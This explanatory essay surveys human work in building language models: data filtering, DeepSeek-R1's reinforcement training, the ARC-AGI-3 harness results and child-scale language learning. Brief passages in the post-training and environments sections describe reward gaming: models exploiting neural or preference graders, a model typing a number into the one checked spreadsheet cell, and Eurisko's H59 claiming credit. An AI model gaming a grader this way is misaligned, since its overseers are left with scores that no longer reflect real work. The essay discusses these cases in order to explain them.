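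The most important step was the quality filter, a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. Li's team trained it to recognise pages that resemble either popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language, or instructions with answers written mostly by GPT-4. This worked better than using Wikipedia as the model of good text, so people's choice of examples clearly matters. The team also asked AI researchers and students to judge pages, but filters that agreed more closely with those judgments did not produce better models.

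Penedo's team had a language model grade about half a million pages for educational value, from 0 to 5, and trained a classifier on the grades. Keeping only the pages that the classifier scored 3 or above raised models' scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A stricter threshold raised scores on knowledge tests further but significantly lowered them on two tests of everyday situations. A filter that favours textbooks seems to remove some of the ordinary writing from which a model learns common sense.

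Work published in 2025 continued in both directions. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC combined several quality filters and used a language model to rewrite some of the text. After training on a trillion tokens, a model using its best subset scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than a model of the same size using DataComp-LM's selection. The full collection contained about four times as much unique human text as DataComp-LM's, which matters for long training runs. Hugging Face adjusted the data mix for its small model SmolLM2 by hand during training, based on the model's performance in the previous stage.

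These studies are strong evidence against the light-engineering claim. The text is raw only in the sense that its writers did not write it for a machine. Nobody labels the individual words, but people write the filters, choose the examples that define quality, set the thresholds and revise the mix after seeing test results.

### Rogers's argument

Anna Rogers, who works on language processing, concludes that language models are a poor example of Sutton's bitter lesson. Her post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* appeared in 2026 in the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. She sets aside the stronger claim that scale is all anyone needs, because she doubts that many language researchers believe it.

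Even Sutton's more modest claim, she argues, has a loophole. He writes about the knowledge that researchers build into a system and overlooks the knowledge in its training data. In chess and Go the data cost nothing but computation, researchers can choose which positions to learn from, and every result is equally reliable. Text is different in each respect. Somebody had to write it, researchers must train on what exists, and its quality depends on why people wrote it. Scaling has therefore made the field more dependent on human knowledge. (Sutton himself has described language models as partly a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.)

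Rogers compares data selection with older, hand-written language software. Programmers used to write hundreds of patterns. Now, she argues, researchers collect hundreds of examples of each pattern, chosen to raise scores on particular benchmarks. This works for common patterns, which make up much of language. If there are a million patterns, and the frequency of each is proportional to one divided by its rank, the most common thousand account for 52% of all occurrences, so almost any large sample will cover them. The rarest 900,000 account for 16%, and each appears less than once in 1.4 million occurrences. Nobody knows which of these rare patterns a model has missed, so developers fix failures one at a time as users find them.

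Rogers's FrontierMath example is weaker. OpenAI had access to most of this set of hard mathematics problems when it reported results on them, and the benchmark's makers did not disclose this at first. Rogers takes this as a sign that even a leading company thinks task-specific human knowledge is the best strategy. But access does not show that OpenAI used the problems in training, and she notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access.

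### The reply

The obvious reply to Rogers is that people wrote the Web for one another, not to encode knowledge for a machine as Cyc's staff did. No researcher listed the rules for resolving pronouns or decided how the network should represent a birthday party. Sun observes that language models often work without explicitly constructed knowledge bases or hand-written reasoning rules. These models therefore largely avoid the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warns against.

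This answers her comparison with hand-written patterns, because a network trained on examples can handle sentences that no one selected or foresaw, while a pattern covers the cases its programmer thought of. It does not answer her main point about where the knowledge comes from. A language model's knowledge of birthday parties comes from people who have been to them. The scaling formula also supports her on this point, because a larger network cannot remove the error caused by limited data.

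Still, the success of language models is good evidence that a system can acquire a great deal of human knowledge through a general learning rule, without anyone coding it by hand.

### How much text is left

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a likely range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same rate. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, about an eighth of the central estimate. As of late 2026, pretraining is still the first stage in building large language models. Many leading companies do not publish how much text they use for it, so outsiders cannot tell how close those companies are to the limit.

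Websites have also begun to restrict crawlers. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, studied the sites behind C4, a widely used training set. By 2024, more than a quarter of its most important and actively maintained sources had told crawlers not to collect their pages, most of them within a single year. Rogers expects models to keep needing new human writing because the world keeps changing. She wants methods that trace a model's output to its sources, so that people who contribute good knowledge can get credit and have a reason to continue.

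Developers can get more out of the text they have. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same data are almost as good as new data, after which the benefit fades. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how to train a model with plenty of computation but a fixed amount of text. They used much stronger penalties on large weights and averaged the predictions of several networks. From small experiments with 200 million tokens, they estimated that this could match a standard method given about five times as much data. The error that the scaling formula attributes to limited data therefore depends on the training method.

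Synthetic text, written by another model, is the other main response. In slides for the same conference, Rogers (2026) argues that it can improve form but not content. A model can produce endless examples of summaries, but the facts in them have to come from people. An experiment by the Chinese company Moonshot AI for its Kimi K2 model (2025) is consistent with this. A model trained ten times on the same factual text answered 23.8% of factual test questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewritten versions answered 28.9%. The rewriting was not meant to add facts, but it made the existing ones easier to learn.

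The proportion of synthetic text matters too. Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models and found that, with large training sets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training only on web text.

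If each model learns only from the output of the one before, rare knowledge disappears. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a thousand, and a model generates a thousand documents for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, in which case no later model in the chain can learn it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this decline, called model collapse, in *Nature*. A group led by Matthias Gerstgrasser found that adding synthetic text to the human text, rather than replacing the human text, can prevent it.

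Rogers's rule has exceptions where a computer can check the result. A program that passes its tests, or a proof that a proof checker accepts, can be new and correct even if no person wrote it. But a computer has no such check for claims about what guests bring to a birthday party, so for those a model still depends on what people have written.

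## What is added after pretraining: DeepSeek-R1 and ARC-AGI-3

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This was a sensible prediction because such requests often come in lists, but it didn't help the user. Post-training uses chosen examples, human preferences or rewarded tasks to teach the pretrained model to answer.

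Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for training after pretraining in 2022 with InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers, a second network learnt to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many.

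All of this relied on human examples and judgments. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that started from the same pretrained network, and comparing them helps to show how much of that human input is necessary. R1-Zero learnt only by reinforcement on questions whose answers a computer could check, with no worked examples. R1 went through several further stages of training.

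### How R1-Zero learnt

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe both models in *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* that September. The team gave R1-Zero a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer, in separate marked sections. A program compared the answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for using the sections properly, but its reasoning was not graded. The team also avoided neural-network graders, because models learn to exploit their mistakes in long training runs.

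For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Training compared each answer's reward with those of the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving out the reward for format, the results are:

| Right answers out of 16 | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
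|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less probable. A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Two further terms in the formula keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and the other is a small penalty for drifting from a recent copy of the model.

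Every token of a right answer, including any false starts, gets the same credit, much as Friedberg's Learner credited all 64 instructions of a successful program. The method works here because pretraining has already produced a model that succeeds fairly often. If the model has a 15.6% chance of answering a question correctly, 93% of its groups will contain at least one right answer. For a learner that succeeds once in 100,000 tries, only one group in 6,250 would contain one.

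The model initially scored 15.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. After 10,400 training steps, in which it wrote about 5.3 million answers, it scored 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. Both scores are far above the average for human contestants. The model's reasoning also grew longer, though it was not rewarded for length, and it increasingly reviewed its own work. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often.

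The team made one important intervention, doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps. Both accuracy and answer length then jumped.

### What DeepSeek added to make R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. Its reward gave it no reason to avoid this, since a right answer earned the same in any mixture of languages. It was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered. R1 began again from the pretrained network and went through four stages:

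1. Fine-tuning on thousands of worked examples. R1-Zero produced the reasoning, the team kept only readable solutions with right answers, and people rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked its output.
2. Reinforcement learning on checkable questions, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance.
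3. Fine-tuning on the best answers from the second stage mixed with general material, about 800,000 examples in all according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field.
4. More reinforcement learning, this time with two networks that scored helpfulness and safety. The team used these preference scores only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model started to exploit them.

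The scores after each stage show what the extra work achieved:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 1444 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 71.7% | 1534 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 1687 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 1746 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 2029 |

On AIME, all the added stages together raised the score by less than two points, which is at most one question on so short an exam. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics contest and a set of graduate-level science questions. So the model's reasoning ability in these subjects did not come from the human examples. Those examples did make it much better at doing what a user asks, and the full process also made it considerably better at programming. Guo and colleagues warn against reading too much into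 R1's lifelike first-person style, which they say reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason without anyone demonstrating the steps. It only partly supports the claim that little engineering is needed, because people still had to collect the questions and write the programs that checked the answers.

### Whether the training creates abilities

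Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gave R1-Zero new abilities or made it use ones it already had. Guo and colleagues lean towards the second view. The pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and some web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. They think pretraining on this data enabled the network to generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

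In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested the idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose that training has the following effect on two problems:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
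| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average score with one attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | over 99% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better with one attempt, but it can no longer find a solution that the original could. Yue's team found this pattern in several families of models. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

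Lucky guesses explain some of the original models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Guessing doesn't explain all of it, because Yue's team found valid reasoning in some of the original models' solutions to difficult problems. But a person who doesn't know the answer usually can't tell which attempt is right, so raising the chance of success on the first attempt is a real gain even if the original models could already produce every solution with enough attempts.

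A group at Nvidia led by Mingjie Liu reported a different result a month later. After a longer training run on more varied tasks, its small model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile the findings. The study used artificial problems, so the researchers knew exactly what each model's pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do when the training problems were slightly too hard for it, but added little when they were already easy or far too hard.

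This is consistent with the group-relative reward, which is zero when every answer is wrong, and with Lenat's argument that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because one of two equally bad players still wins. A model that writes random tokens would almost never solve an olympiad problem, so R1-Zero's success depended on pretraining on text that people had written.

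### Environments and graders

To train a model for office work, developers need training environments in addition to exam questions. Each environment has a task, a place to do it, such as a copy of a website or a spreadsheet, and a grader that decides whether to reward the result.

DeepSeek's preparations show why this is laborious. It assembled about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic for reinforcement learning, leaving out mathematical proofs because it could not reliably check them by program. It also collected several thousand programming contest problems whose test cases were secret, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs to generate new tests. The team then threw out any test that rejected a solution known to be correct and, of the rest, kept those that caught solutions known to be wrong. It could do this because contestants had already submitted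 both kinds of solution, whereas a new office task has no such collection.

A model trained with a careless grader learns the wrong thing. If the task is to build a financial forecast and the grader checks only one cell, the model can earn the reward by typing a number into that cell instead of building the forecast. Eurisko had the same kind of gap, and its heuristic H59 got credit for other rules' discoveries.

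By late 2025, making environments had become an industry. Data-labelling companies such as Surge AI and Mercor built them, as did newer firms such as Mechanize. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. One researcher told Epoch AI, for its January 2026 guide to the trade, that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, a set as large as DeepSeek's would cost between $16 million and $160 million, though DeepSeek took many of its questions from existing exams and contests.

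Companies pay because the method works. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress came from post-training alone.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) draws a pessimistic conclusion from this industry. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, it is pointless to train them in advance to use Excel or a web browser, since people don't rehearse every piece of software they might one day need. If models won't soon learn this way, he argues, AGI is not near.

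Patel's example is a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that image classification was easy to train for. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a separate training process for every small task would cost more than it saved. A human worker learns a hundred such tasks from a few words of explanation.

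One reply is that teaching a skill once, centrally, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says that most jobs depend on knowledge particular to one company. Another reply is that developers only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers will then discover how to make a better learner. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that automating AI research would not require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

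The argument is better evidence of what companies expect than of what is possible. Even a company that expected models to learn on the job within three years might still buy environments now, because it has products to sell in the meantime. The dilemma also leaves out a third possibility, that practice in thousands of environments makes a model better at learning in new ones. GPT-3 became able to learn from examples in its input although nobody had trained it to do that. A test on unfamiliar tasks can help to show whether practice in environments generalises in this way.

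### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 as a test made up of small turn-based games on a grid. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a model that succeeds only after a lot of trial and error scores badly. ARC Prize keeps the games for its main results private, although developers can train on similar games.

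A model plays the ARC-AGI-3 games through a harness, software that shows it each new frame, passes on its actions and controls how much of the earlier turns it can still see. In July 2026 OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness was part of the reason its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary, a step called compaction. With these changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

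When GPT-6 Astra appeared in early September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Suppose that Astra presses a switch, sees a bar grow and concludes that each press adds one cell. In the Standard harness, that conclusion survives only if Astra writes it in the notes that it carries forward. In the Provider Adapter harness, its hidden reasoning remains available on the next turn, and compaction summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the total cost of each run, here rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

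| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Both harnesses used the same network and games, so the gap comes from the engineering around the model. The choice of harness made more difference than reasoning effort did. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the gap between the harnesses at that setting probably comes mostly from how they handle a long history.

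OpenAI had already argued in July that such a test always measures a model together with its settings, and that the fair settings are those its products use. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so removing that reasoning tests them in conditions they were not trained for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied at the time that companies can be compared fairly only under one standard set-up. It still thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down, but it now publishes both results.

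Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. The lower score understates what Astra can work out, since a person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly. But a person with that problem and a notebook would soon learn to take very good notes. Astra learned this only partly, although it invented a compact notation for its plans and the state of each game.

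Better models also contributed a great deal. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5, the best model before Astra, scored 30.2%. The widely reported jump from 7.8% to 99.9% combined a better model with a different harness. In the Standard harness alone, OpenAI's score rose by 55 points, more than the 37-point gap between Astra's best results in the two harnesses.

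The adapter contains no facts about the games. Like AlphaGo Zero's tree search, it is general machinery, but people had to design it and the system does much worse without it. Other harnesses contain far more. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, a copy of a list of experimental results, includes a "Human Intelligence Harness" that ARC Prize made in April 2026 to include as much human intelligence as it could. It scored 95.3%, marked with an asterisk, while a general-purpose harness that offered memory and the ability to run code scored 5.2%. A high score is therefore little evidence of a learner's ability unless one knows what its harness contains.

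Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list does not identify the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches Astra's Provider Adapter result, so the new scores are probably not comparable with the 62.7%. Several other recent models score below 10%.

These results weaken Patel's argument but don't refute it. Astra, run in the adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels in games it had not seen. This is fast learning from experience that preparation for particular office software cannot explain. But the games, unlike a job, have fixed rules and a definite end. Astra also keeps what it learns in its notes and history, without changing its weights. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation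 and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

### When the learner does the engineering

The added engineering has so far counted against the light-engineering claim because people did it, but models now do a growing share. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the 26% figure, and people still supervised the work.

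The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share of engineering it does. A programmer who decides what to build, describes it in a paragraph and rejects two bad versions may not type any of the final code. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern, but it also said that people still set its research priorities.

ARC Prize's tests include a clearer case. In an experimental harness that let Astra run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go, and checked its predictions against what happened. AlphaGo Zero's designers had to supply its search procedure, whereas Astra wrote its own once people had given it a place to run programs.

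Engineering of this kind should not count against the learning approach. The point of Turing's child machine was to save people work, and a learner that builds what it needs for a new task saves more work than one that needs a programmer. But if people first had to build thousands of programming environments, some of the work was only moved to an earlier stage. A useful measure would be how much new human work each further ability requires. If developers still have to buy a new set of environments for every profession, the claim that the approach needs only light engineering fails, even if models write all the code.

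Models might also come to build the environments, as DeepSeek's did when it wrote test cases, but the graders would be hard to check. DeepSeek could check its tests against solutions that people had already shown to be right or wrong. A model that writes both the task and the grader may make the same mistake in each, as NELL's two learners did with "cookies". Its score would then keep rising while its work got no better.

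## Learning from a child's experience, and the argument from innate structure

Children learn to talk without filtered web pages, automatic graders or purpose-built training environments. By the age of five, a child has heard about 50 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on roughly half a million times as many. Children may need so few words because they also see, touch and act, or because evolution has given them structure that lets them learn from little experience. Researchers have begun to investigate these explanations by training neural networks on what children see and hear.

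### Sixty-one hours from one head camera

For *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues used 61 hours of recordings from a child who wore a head-mounted camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. The recordings covered about 1% of his waking life over that period.

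The model consists of two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, or vector, and had first learnt to do so from the child's unlabelled video alone. The other gives each word a vector and averages these over an utterance. Training brings the vectors of a frame and an utterance closer together if they occurred at the same time, and pushes them apart if they did not. For frame i in a batch of pairs, the loss is

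loss = −ln [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

Here vᵢ is the frame's vector, uᵢ is the vector of its own utterance, and the sum runs over every utterance in the batch. A second term compares each utterance with all the frames in the same way. The constant τ, which is 0.07 in the group's later work, sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose a batch has four pairs, and a frame's similarity is 0.3 to its own utterance and 0.1 to each of the others. The model then gives the right utterance a probability of 85%, for a loss of 0.16. If all four similarities were equal, the probability would be 25% and the loss 1.39.

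If adults often say "ball" when something round is in view, the word's vector moves towards the vectors of those frames. This happens without anyone telling the model that "ball" names an object or where in the frame to look.

To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four images, and it chose the image whose vector was closest. They compared it with CLIP, an OpenAI model of the same general kind that had learnt from 400 million captioned images on the web:

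| Model | 22 concepts, in frames from the child's video | 64 kinds of object, on a white background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances randomly re-paired | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The re-paired version did little better than guessing, so the model must have learnt from words and sights occurring together. The model's score on the child's own video is close to CLIP's, but this overstates its ability, because frames from a moving toddler's camera are hard even for CLIP, which did poorly on words such as "floor" and "hand". On clear pictures of single objects, CLIP was almost perfect, while the model trained on the child's video was only modestly better than chance.

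One of the model's mistakes was to associate "hand" with sand, because the adults mostly talked about hands when the child was playing in sand. Unlike the model, a child can also feel and move their hands.

The test covered only things and places that a still picture can show. The model received written words already separated by spaces, whereas an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. The model also went over the same recordings many times. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that it had help from the child. He turned to look at things, and his parents responded to what he was doing, so a working human brain had partly selected the training data.

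The experiment still weakens one argument for innate structure. Some psychologists had thought that children could not start learning words without built-in assumptions, for example that different words have different meanings. The model began to learn common nouns without these assumptions, though this does not show that children learn without them.

### Three children and 500 hours

Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child’s Egocentric Input*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children. They used automatic transcription, which gave them seven times as many utterances. (The transcription program had itself learnt from far more speech than any child hears.)

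On the original test, a model trained on new videos of the first child scored 57.1%, so it had not simply memorised particular scenes. With all of his recordings, about 3.5 times the original data, the score was 63.2%, so more data of the same kind helped only a little. Changing the language network or adding next-word prediction made no consistent difference.

Separate models for the three children, each tested on 41 concepts in video of the same child, scored 51%, 49% and 43%. Vong and Lake suspect that the scores differ because the children had different numbers of moments when speech clearly matched the scene. They counted 9,320 such moments for the first child, 3,514 for the second and 3,223 for the third, whose parents often talked to each other about something out of view. The scores and counts rank the children in the same order, but with three children this would happen by chance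 one time in six. The first child had about 2.7 times as many of these moments as the second, but his model scored only two points higher.

Other researchers have added structure to such models. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) describes a model that learns from moving video with part of the picture hidden to imitate the eye's blind spot. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) builds in the concept of an object, which Drescher's program had to construct for itself. The system divides each frame into candidate objects, tracks them for a short time around an utterance, and matches the utterance to the set of tracked objects instead of the whole frame. This addresses the problem that the thing a parent names may be a small part of a cluttered scene or absent at that moment.

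### Language from 100 million words

Cameras record only a small part of a child's life, but researchers can easily match the amount of language a child hears. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) invited teams to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. This competition, the BabyLM challenge, has run every year since. The organisers supply a collection of text, about 29% of which is transcribed conversation with children. The rest includes children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles. Teams may also assemble their own text within the limit. Since 2025, teams may train a model on at most ten times its word limit in total, counting repeats, because earlier teams with more computing power had gained by training on the same text many times.

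The most widely used test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was the best of the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed in September 2026. It got 81% right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with about 90% for an individual person. Some BabyLM models matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had trained on trillions of tokens, so most of the extra text improves results very little on this test.

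Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, provide figures that help to separate the effects of data and design. These are average scores over a range of language tasks:

| Word limit | Plain GPT-2 | GPT-BERT | Best new entry in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 49.1 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| 100 million | 55.4 | 63.0 | 58.4 |

GPT-2 and GPT-BERT trained on the same text in each row. GPT-BERT scored about eight points higher, more than the six or so points either model gained from ten times as much text. Part of this lead may come from better tuning, since the organisers meant GPT-2 as a simple baseline. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones, using an architecture designed for small amounts of text. The 2025 winner in the smaller track also changed the training objective, by hiding the words the model was worst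 at predicting.

Several ideas based on how children learn have done less well. Many teams ordered their training text from easy to hard, but this brought no consistent gain. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, the 2026 call for papers, reports that no model that learnt from a larger model's feedback had beaten the best text-only models, and that no entry using pictures had beaten the organisers' baselines. Few teams tried either approach, so this is weak evidence that pictures and feedback cannot help.

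Data preparation was more important in the new multilingual track of 2026, which covers English, Dutch and Chinese. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) raised their score by 11 points with a larger network, a vocabulary of single characters, and text that a large language model had summarised and translated. Their model ranked first when they submitted it. But the model that rewrote the text had learnt from far more than 100 million words, so the result is weak evidence of what a learner could do with a child's input alone.

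### Grammar that children rarely hear

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not work out grammar from what they hear unless innate constraints ruled out most of the possibilities. For example, to turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front and asks, "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who had heard only simple questions might move the first one and say, "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children seldom make this mistake, although they rarely hear examples that would rule it out.

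According to Bazin and colleagues, GPT-2, a small language model, scores barely above chance on forming questions after training on up to 50 million words, and going from 10 million to 50 million doesn't help. They conclude that such models have not refuted Chomsky's argument, but they don't claim that the failure proves him right. A child usually knows what a sentence is about, while the models have only the words, so they could be failing because they lack meaning rather than innate grammar.

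They also found that models learn about as much grammar from Wikipedia as from speech to children. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much grammar a child would learn from Wikipedia alone.

### Start-up software

Brenden Lake, the senior researcher on the head-camera studies, had earlier argued for giving machines more structure. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argue that people learn quickly because they build causal models of the world, combine familiar parts into new ideas and use what they learnt on earlier tasks. Infants also have what the paper calls "start-up software", basic ideas about objects and other people's goals. By two months, for example, they expect objects to go on existing and not to pass through each other.

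One of the paper's examples is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's 2015 Atari system played for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for two hours. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the system would need retraining.

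The tester had decades of experience before those two hours, so the comparison is less damaging to the learning approach than it seems. It shows that prior knowledge makes learning faster, but that knowledge could itself be learnt. Lake and colleagues accept this, and leave open whether the start-up software is innate or acquired very early. Later systems have also narrowed the gap. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that beat the typical human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, though it still did very badly on Frostbite.

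### The genome is too small for a wiring diagram

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than acquired through clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured brains, which let them learn the rest quickly.

But the genome cannot list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so can carry 2 bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them, called synapses. Specifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits.

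| | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the genome | 3 × 10⁹ × 2 | 6 × 10⁹ |
| One bit for each synapse | 10¹⁴ × 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| The target of each synapse | 10¹⁴ × 37 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

Listing the target of every synapse in the human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the human genome can hold. Even one bit per synapse, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would take nearly 17,000 times the genome's capacity. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons that form about 7,000 synapses. Listing their targets would take some 58,000 bits, well within the 200 million its genome can hold.

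Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The human genome can specify wiring only through rules much shorter than a full description of that wiring.

### Why a small genome can still build in a lot

The genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, but it could still determine much of the wiring through short rules, so experience need not supply nearly everything. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", for example, fixes the wiring of a grid of any size. A convolutional network likewise uses one small set of weights at every position in an image. The calculation excludes almost all possible wiring diagrams, just as short programs can produce only a tiny fraction of long sequences, but some of the remaining diagrams are very elaborate.

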